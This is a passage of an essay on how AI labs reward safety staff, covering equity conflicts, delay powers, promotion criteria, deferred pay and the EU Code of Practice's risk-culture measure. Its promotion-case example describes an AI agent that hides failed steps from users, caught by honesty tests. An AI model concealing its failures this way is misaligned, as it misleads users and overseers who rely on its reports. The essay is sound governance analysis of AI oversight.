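The model assumes that employers can see how committed each worker is and that pay doesn't change that commitment. Both assumptions are doubtful at a lab. Anthropic's culture interview probably reveals little about motives, and a large bonus might lead someone to see safety as just a way to earn money. The social researcher Richard Titmuss made a similar argument in 1970 about paying people to donate blood. Besley and Ghatak left the effect of pay on commitment for later research.

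*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes a field experiment in Mexico that tested whether higher pay attracts less committed applicants. The government was recruiting 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. It advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month in 65 randomly chosen places and 3,750 pesos in 41 others. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

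In J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, applicants who saw the higher salary scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on intelligence and 0.09 higher on motivation for public service. The difference in motivation is very small, since a random applicant from the high-pay group would outscore one from the low-pay group about 52.5% of the time. But the objection predicts lower motivation in the high-pay group. People offered the higher salary were also 15 percentage points more likely to accept the job than those offered the lower salary, 43% of whom accepted.

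The most likely explanation is that some people were both able and committed but had better offers elsewhere. Applicants in the high-pay group had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They resemble B in the four-candidate example. B wants to do safety work but can't ignore a large pay cut.

The Mexican study didn't follow the recruits into their jobs, but an experiment in Zambia, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, did. It is also more relevant to prestige and promotion at labs because it varied the appeal of a career instead of the salary. Health workers attracted by a civil service career had more skill and ambition than those attracted by "doing good". They also delivered more services and achieved better health outcomes.

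Neither experiment settles whether rewarding safety work would backfire at AI labs. The Mexican salaries were about $375 and $500 a month, and the higher one may attract different people than a package worth $1 million a year would. Applicants also had a reason to appear public-spirited in an exam that could get them a job. Both experiments studied whom a job attracts, so they don't show whether high rewards weaken commitment after people are hired.

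A lab could test whether better rewards attract less committed people by comparing recruits hired before and after a pay rise. If the newer recruits were much more likely to leave safety for a slightly better-paid capabilities job, the rise probably did attract less committed people. If rewards weakened the commitment of existing staff, those staff might stop doing useful things that don't count toward a bonus, such as helping another team investigate a flaw.

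### Safety staff with shares in the company

A safety researcher who holds shares can lose money by recommending a delay, and this conflict is strongest just before a large payout. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns, the company had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the board reinstated Altman. Staff had other reasons to want him back, including loyalty and fear that the company would collapse, so nobody can tell how much the money mattered.

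Promising to give shares away doesn't remove the conflict. Anthropic's founders have pledged about $112 billion to charity, but Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of the company's giving depends on its share price. Anthropic also matches employees' donations at up to three to one. Suppose Ruth pledges shares worth $1 million and the company adds $3 million in shares. A 5% fall in the price would cost her charities $200,000. If she had kept her shares, she would have lost $50,000. If she cares more about the charities than about her own wealth, the pledge may make her more reluctant to cause a delay.

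Selling shares reduces the conflict. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Holding shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster could ruin the company. But an accident could harm the public far more than it harms shareholders, who can't lose more than their shares are worth.

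People without shares in a lab can criticise it more freely. Coxon, a whistleblower, resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His resignation post warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and it got more than 115 million views. His warning is easier to trust because he gave up his equity.

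The best argument for keeping well-paid safety staff inside labs is that outsiders usually see less and find out later. Coxon reached a huge audience, but after resigning he could no longer test an unreleased model or argue against its launch in a meeting. The UK's AI Security Institute published worrying results on GPT-6 Astra only after the model was on sale. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because of its own tests. Outside testers may also depend on a lab for access, so owning no shares in it doesn't make them fully independent.

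The conflict is real but hard to measure from outside. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect the stock market listing to test the company's commitment to safety. A lab could test for the conflict by giving the same evaluation results for an unnamed model to its safety staff and to equally expert outsiders who own no shares. If the staff approved the release much more often, equity would be one likely reason, though they might also trust their employer more. The evidence would be stronger if the same people became stricter after selling most of their shares.

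### Safety as somebody else's job

A prestigious safety department could make everyone else less careful. Suppose 100 engineers each spend two hours a week looking for safety problems in their own work, for a total of 200 hours. The lab then hires five full-time specialists, who add another 200 hours. If the engineers decide that safety is now the specialists' job and stop looking, the total falls back to 200 hours a week. The lab may then be worse off than before, because the engineers know their own systems better than the specialists do.

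Something like this may have happened in banks, where traders seem to have policed themselves less once a chief risk officer was in charge. A separate department can also make its members easier to ignore. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that an "AI safety person" who talks about extreme risks is easier for colleagues to dismiss than an engineer who is seriously worried.

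Giving safety staff low status doesn't make other people careful. NASA's safety careers had lost prestige before the Columbia accident, and the shuttle programme failed to act on the danger from foam. Some safety work also needs specialists, since most engineers have never designed a test for deception. Google's reliability engineers had high status, but developers still had to deal with the excess work their own services caused. The danger therefore seems to come less from a safety department's prestige than from letting everyone else hand their problems to it.

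A lab could look at who reports safety flaws. If people outside the safety department used to find half of the flaws and now find a fifth, and the total hasn't risen, those people have probably stopped looking. It would also be a bad sign if product teams planned launches without any safety testing until the department asked for it.

### Does lab safety work give cover to scaling?

Some critics think safety researchers shouldn't work at frontier labs, however well the labs reward them. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also make the models easier to sell, and research on dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them. On this view, prestige makes safety work more harmful, because a famous safety team makes the lab look more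 serious about safety.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed in a reply to Ellen, saying that a job at a lab, sometimes even one outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone less concerned will take it, and the lab's staff will gradually become less concerned overall. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a persuasive minority can change the views of a whole organisation.

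This disagreement is partly about whether to consider one person's choice or many people's. A single researcher who refuses a job probably changes little, because the lab hires somebody else. Ellen is more interested in what would happen if career advisers and the wider safety community stopped recommending these jobs. That could damage a lab's reputation and make committed people harder to recruit, but it would also leave fewer people inside who might object to a launch.

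Having a safety team doesn't guarantee a lab a good reputation among people worried about AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Safety tests can change what a lab releases, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Critics could respond that OpenAI soon released a successor and may have gained a reputation for caution in the meantime.

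The critics' claim would be easier to judge if labs asked new capabilities staff whether they would have joined without the safety team, and recorded how often that team delayed or changed a launch. If many recruits said they would not have joined, and the team had affected almost no launches in several years, the team would be helping the lab grow without making its models much safer.

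## Which rewards could make safety work a high-status path?

A lab could raise the standing of safety work in seven ways. It could give safety staff the power to delay a release, offer them the same levels and pay as capabilities staff, count prevented harm in promotion cases, require safety experience for leadership roles, credit safety contributors by name, make bonuses depend on meeting safety requirements, and defer some pay so that it can be cut after a failure. Labs publish little about pay and promotion, so some may already use one of these measures without outsiders knowing.

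### Power to delay a release

One simple option is to let any evaluator hold a launch for five working days by filing a written finding. A senior safety officer would then decide whether to lift or extend the hold and give the board written reasons. This would change evaluators' influence more than their pay or rank. It would probably also raise their standing, because product managers who need an evaluator's agreement have a reason to consult her early.

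Giving safety staff authority that managers can't simply overrule has the best supporting evidence from other industries. The people responsible for safety in US Navy reactors and for reliability at Google had influence largely because they had this authority.

The most senior people at labs have a version of this power. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still make the final decision on deployment. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of labs' safety policies, reports that OpenAI has a safety advisory group that makes recommendations. The company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. Ruth would still have to persuade one of these people.

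OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would give safety staff a say earlier, while a model is still in training and problems are easier to fix. The company called its guidelines initial and said it was still working on a framework.

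A lab can also take such a power away. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July version still makes a much narrower promise to delay in some situations, for example if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

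The power to delay a launch only works if evaluators aren't punished for delays that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose 5 of every 100 planned launches have a serious flaw, and a good test catches 90% of the flawed models but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Evaluators who follow the test will hold about 14 launches, and only 4.5 of those holds will be justified. If the lab counts unnecessary holds against evaluators, it will punish them for about two thirds of their holds, even though they followed a good test.

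Product managers could undermine the power by scheduling tests so late that any hold looks unreasonable, or by lobbying for a safety officer who rarely says no. Evaluators could abuse it to win unrelated arguments. The time limit and the written reasons make both kinds of abuse easier to spot. Delays would still cost money, and for a flagship model the cost could be very large.

### Equal levels and pay bands

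A lab could put safety and capabilities researchers on one ladder, with the same salary range and share grants at each level. There is reasonably good evidence that this helps with recruiting. In the Mexican field experiment, higher pay attracted more able applicants without putting off committed ones. The evidence that it would give safety researchers more influence is much weaker, since NASA's safety engineers were mostly on the same government pay scale as its designers and still struggled to be heard.

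Equal bands are easy to get around. In the invented example below, both teams have the same salary at each level.

| Level | Salary | Capabilities staff | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $350,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | $450,000 | 40% | 35% |
| 6 | $600,000 | 20% | 5% |

Safety staff earn about 10% less than capabilities staff on average ($397,500 compared with $440,000), even though the lab can truthfully advertise equal pay at every level. The lab would have to check whether people with similar experience are on the same level, and whether it makes exceptional offers outside the pay bands.

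Anthropic comes closest to equal pay bands, with fixed levels and matching pay ranges for some safety and capabilities jobs. A rich lab can afford equal bands, since raising 200 people's pay by $50,000 each costs $10 million a year. They become expensive if a rival offers capabilities staff very large pay packages and the lab wants to match those offers for everyone.

### A promotion case for harm that never happened

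Suppose Ruth tests a new AI agent before its launch and finds that it sometimes hides failed steps from users. The lab delays the launch by three weeks to fix the flaw, and no harm ever occurs. At a lab that promotes people for launches, her manager might write:

> Ruth ran the honesty tests for our new agent, which went on sale on 23 April and had 4 million users by June. She wrote 40 new test scenarios and worked closely with the training team, which fixed one reporting flaw. The original launch date was 2 April.

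Most of this is about other people's success, and the last sentence counts against Ruth. The panel can look up how much the lab lost in sales during the three-week delay. To show that the delay was worth it, she would need to prove how much harm the flaw would have done, and she has no victims to point to because the lab fixed it in time.

A lab that counts prevented harm would ask for different evidence. Her manager could then write:

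> Before testing, Ruth wrote that the launch should wait if the agent hid more than 1% of failed steps. It hid 60 of 2,000 (3%). A second team repeated the test using her instructions and got 2.7%. She recommended a delay, and the training team took three weeks to fix the flaw. The fixed agent hid 4 of 2,000 (0.2%). In June, with the customers' permission, we ran the old version on copies of 10,000 real tasks, and it hid 28 more failures than the version on sale.

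If customers give the agent 5 million tasks a month, the fix prevents about 14,000 hidden failures in that time. The comparison is possible because a lab can keep the rejected version of a model and run it safely in isolation, whereas an aircraft maker can't fly passengers in a rejected design. This method works for frequent, mild failures like this one, but a test of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly miss a flaw that causes a disaster once in 100 million.

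| What the panel wants to know | Evidence under launch-based criteria | Evidence under revised criteria |
|---|---|---|
| What did she achieve? | Launch date and number of users | Failure rates before and after the fix |
| Was the delay justified? | Losses the flaw would have caused | Her threshold, and what she knew when she recommended the delay |
| Was it her work? | Thanks from the product team | Her dated test plan |
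| Can we trust the result? | Her manager's word | The second team's test |
| Was it hard enough for the next level? | Size of the launch | Opinions from experts outside the lab |

The revised case doesn't guarantee Ruth a promotion, since an outside expert might say that any competent evaluator would have found the flaw. But she would then be turned down because of the quality of her work rather than because no accident happened. She would also deserve credit if the June comparison had shown that real customers hardly ever triggered the flaw, as long as her recommendation was sensible in March.

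Evaluators who find nothing should also be judged fairly. If 30 trials reveal no hidden failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, but after 3,000 such trials it is very unlikely to be above 0.1%. A panel should therefore ask how many trials the evaluator ran and whether her test could have found a flaw. A colleague can check the test by secretly training a flaw into a copy of the model and seeing whether the test detects it.

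There is some evidence from science that judging a plan before its result is known changes what people report. In a "registered report", a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows how it will turn out. The psychologist Anne Scheel and two colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, which may explain part of the difference.

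Outside experts make it harder for a manager to exaggerate, but they often disagree. The agreement that Baig and colleagues measured before discussion implied that a panel should give one reader's score a weight of only about 0.09. With ten independent readers, the weight for their average rises to

10 × 0.09 / (1 + 9 × 0.09) ≈ 0.5.

Those readers had only a few minutes for each proposal, so a panel that gave people a day might need far fewer than ten.

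Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked out which outsiders to trust, though for reviewing models rather than careers. Anthropic wants the external reviewers of its risk reports to know how tests can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first on-site assessors, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Promotion reviewers would also need access to confidential work, and a lab may be just as reluctant to give it.

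The new criteria could encourage evaluators to set very low thresholds, report trivial flaws or run easy tests that never find a problem. Having a second team approve the test plan in advance would prevent much of this. The main drawback is the staff time required, perhaps a few days per case. No frontier lab has published promotion criteria of this kind. The closest known example is Microsoft's rule that every employee must describe their security work in performance reviews.

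### Safety experience for future leaders

A lab could require people to lead safety work for at least a year before running a large research department. This would make safety work a step toward senior rank, which would give ambitious people a reason to seek it out. Future executives would also gain some understanding of the safety work they may later overrule.

The best precedent comes from the American military. Many officers used to avoid "joint" assignments, in which they worked with other branches, because these posts did little for their careers. In 1986 the Goldwater-Nichols Act generally required a joint assignment for promotion to general or admiral. Congress also expected officers on the Joint Staff to be promoted at least as often as those at their own branch's headquarters. Joint posts became much more attractive, but the armed forces also relied on waivers of the requirement,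 and some officers treated the assignment as a formality.

NASA's advisers at MIT proposed rotating rising stars through safety jobs, although their evidence came from a simulation. No AI lab is known to require this. Mia Glaese's job at OpenAI shows that a safety leader can also take charge of research, but one appointment doesn't mean OpenAI has a policy of promoting safety leaders.

The rule could block promotions for career safety researchers, the people it is meant to help. If a lab appoints ten senior research leaders a year and each must first spend 18 months in a safety post, it needs 15 such posts at any time. If it has only ten senior safety jobs, people serving their 18 months would fill them all. They should therefore lead projects or serve as deputies instead. They may also pick an easy project and leave before anyone can tell whether it worked, so the lab should judge them on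 the result even after they leave.

A lab could adopt the promotion target without the rotation, but it would need to judge the results over more than one year. If 50 safety researchers are eligible and each has a 20% chance of promotion, the lab should expect 10 promotions, but luck could easily produce anywhere from 5 to 15 in a single year.

### Naming people for safety work

Contributor lists that name safety roles and leads change who gets public credit, and they take almost no effort to publish. OpenAI published such lists for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1. Better lists would add a line on what each person did and include shelved models, so that people who tested a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra could prove that they did.

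There is little evidence that such credits affect careers, and they are easy to inflate. A manager can add her own name, or capabilities staff can ask for a safety credit after one meeting. Requiring a sentence about each person's work would discourage this, since colleagues would notice a false one. Labs are less worried about rivals poaching safety leads than about losing people who know secret training methods, so a lab could name its safety leads even if it kept other roles vague.

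### Bonuses and deferred pay for capabilities staff

A lab can also penalize capabilities teams for ignoring safety, for example by withholding their bonuses until their AI model meets its safety requirements. In the multitask model, this raises the reward for safety. It also gives capabilities engineers a reason to help safety evaluators instead of avoiding them. Boeing and Microsoft have both tied some pay to safety or security, but neither has published evidence that this changed anyone's decisions.

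The wording of a bonus's conditions can determine whether an engineer loses money by reporting a flaw. Suppose an engineer who is due a $50,000 bonus notices a serious flaw, and there is a 30% chance that the evaluators will find it without her help. If the bonus requires that nobody finds a serious flaw, reporting it costs her the full $50,000, while keeping quiet costs her $15,000 on average. If the bonus instead requires the team to fix every known flaw before launch, and she forfeits it for hiding one, reporting costs her nothing and keeping quiet still costs $15,000 on average. The lab should also pay the full bonus when the fix delays the launch, because otherwise the team has a reason to argue that the flaw isn't serious.

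Teams could also lobby for easy requirements, though public goals would make this harder. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and tries not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. The company hopes the roadmap will be a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with commercial priorities. Anthropic's policy doesn't link those goals to anyone's bonus, and no frontier lab is publicly known to tie capabilities teams' bonuses to safety goals.

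With deferred pay, a lab holds back part of a bonus or share award for several years and reduces it if a serious problem emerges after launch. European banks must defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take large risks. In 2016 and 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo took back well over $100 million from two executives after its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The case shows that boards can take pay back, but not that doing so prevents failures.

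Deferred pay is a weak deterrent against rare disasters. Suppose a vice-president would lose $1 million in deferred pay after a serious failure, and rushing a launch would earn her $100,000 now but add 2 percentage points to the chance of one. Her expected loss is only $20,000, so she still gains by rushing. The lab would have to defer $5 million to offset the $100,000. She may also leave for a rival that replaces the pay she forfeits.

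When a model fails, it is often unclear who should lose money. Hundreds of people may have worked on the model, and the failure could come from a decision made two versions earlier. Deferred pay therefore suits the few executives who approve releases better than it suits researchers. But even executives may hide a failure or call it minor until their pay is safe.

None of the reported conditions on the Amodeis' share awards at Anthropic concerns safety. US stock market rules require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on incorrect accounts, but those rules wouldn't cover a dangerous model. No lab is publicly known to defer pay that it can cut after a safety failure.

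### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

European rules already touch on how labs reward the people who assess risk. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts prepared and the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety chapter.

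Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign "will promote a healthy risk culture" and make sure that the people responsible for risk take a balanced approach to it. Of the measure's seven example indicators, the one on rewards is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" who assess and reduce risk. This is meant to discourage excessive risk-taking and "encourage an unbiased assessment".

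A lab would have trouble reconciling this with paying evaluators a bonus only if a model launches on time, or having a product manager write their performance reviews. But the measure doesn't mention equal pay, promotion criteria or deferred bonuses. Its indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a lab could point to its staff surveys and reporting channels and argue that it has a healthy culture without changing anyone's incentives.

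Another indicator is that the company doesn't retaliate, including through demotion or "negative evaluations", against people who give information to the authorities. Ruth told only her own managers, so she may not be covered. Measure 8.2 could help her more in her daily work, because it requires management to oversee whether risk staff get suitable money, people, information and computing power.

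There is little guidance on incentives. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting these measures, focuses on who is responsible for what and analyses Measure 8.3 in less depth. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives whistleblower protection and internal challenge as examples of a healthy risk culture but does not mention incentives.

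### Who signed, and who checks

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes Measure 8.3. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties". Companies that refuse must still comply with the law and show their compliance in some other way.

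Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations on these models. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini law firm alert, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions.

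So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories complained that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. None of the reported questions concerned how the labs pay or promote risk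 staff.

### Do the labs' frameworks answer Measure 8.3?

The published frameworks cover raising concerns in much more detail than incentives. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and lets them choose who receives the report, including an executive who doesn't report to the responsible scaling officer. It also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, so many people can notice if the public version is misleading. The policy's governance section doesn't mention pay or promotion. But according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the policy is voluntary and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework deals with legal requirements, so that framework might cover them.

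OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its safety framework under the code. It makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU, and refers readers to another policy for details of release decisions. It doesn't discuss staff incentives, promotion or risk culture. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, which may cover these topics.

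Other labs' 2025 frameworks had even less. The Future of Life Institute found no internal reporting channels or protection from retaliation in Google DeepMind's or Meta's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 companies 10% or less for risk culture. Anthropic scored 50% on that criterion for requiring regular information security training, which has little to do with whether an evaluator can delay a launch without hurting their career. Some of these frameworks have changed since. Labs could look to METR (2025), an example framework for a hypothetical developer, which has a separate heading for promoting a healthy risk culture.

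Written protections may also matter less to staff than what they see happen to their colleagues. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they had followed the working norms of the time and that the firings made former colleagues afraid to speak. They write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This is their side of a disputed case involving a leak to the press, which they deny making. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as evidence against self-regulation. OpenAI could find out how staff reacted to the firings with the kind of anonymous survey that Measure 8.3 suggests.

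### Which devices to try first, and which conflict

The table puts the devices with the strongest evidence first. "None found" means that no public example at a frontier lab has turned up.

| Device | Evidence | Cost to the lab | Known use at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to delay a release | Fairly strong, from other industries | High when someone uses it | Anthropic and OpenAI, for executives and boards |
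| Equal levels and pay bands | Moderate for recruiting, weak for influence | Low to moderate | Anthropic, in part |
| Safety experience for leaders | Moderate, mainly from one military reform | Moderate | None found |
| Promotion cases that count prevented harm | Indirect, from theory and scientific publishing | Low | None found |
| Bonuses that depend on safety requirements | Weak | Low to moderate | None found |
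| Named safety roles in contributor lists | Weak | Very low | OpenAI, 2023–2024 |
| Deferred pay | Weak, especially for rare disasters | High if staff leave | None found |

A lab could start with contributor lists and revised promotion cases, which take little effort and are easy to reverse, so it can try them even on weak evidence. Giving safety staff the power to delay a release is a much greater burden on the lab, but it increases their influence the most. Neither equal pay nor published credit can replace that influence. Deferred pay can wait until the lab has a reliable way to decide who was responsible for a failure.

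Several of these incentives interfere with each other. Bonuses that depend on meeting safety requirements put pressure on whoever decides if a model passes. If 50 colleagues each stand to lose $100,000, failing a model could cost them $5 million in total. Delaying the bonus instead of cancelling it reduces the pressure, and so does having someone outside the team make the decision.

Equal pay for safety and capabilities staff conflicts with evaluators' independence when much of the pay is in shares, because evaluators then lose money from the delays they recommend. The lab could give evaluators who can delay a launch the same total pay but more of it in cash, though they might object if the share price then tripled.

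Rotation weakens the power to delay a launch, because a promising employee who expects to return to a product team next year may not want to stop that team's launch. The final decision should therefore belong to someone with a long appointment and no plans to return to product work, while employees on rotation do the testing and learn from it.
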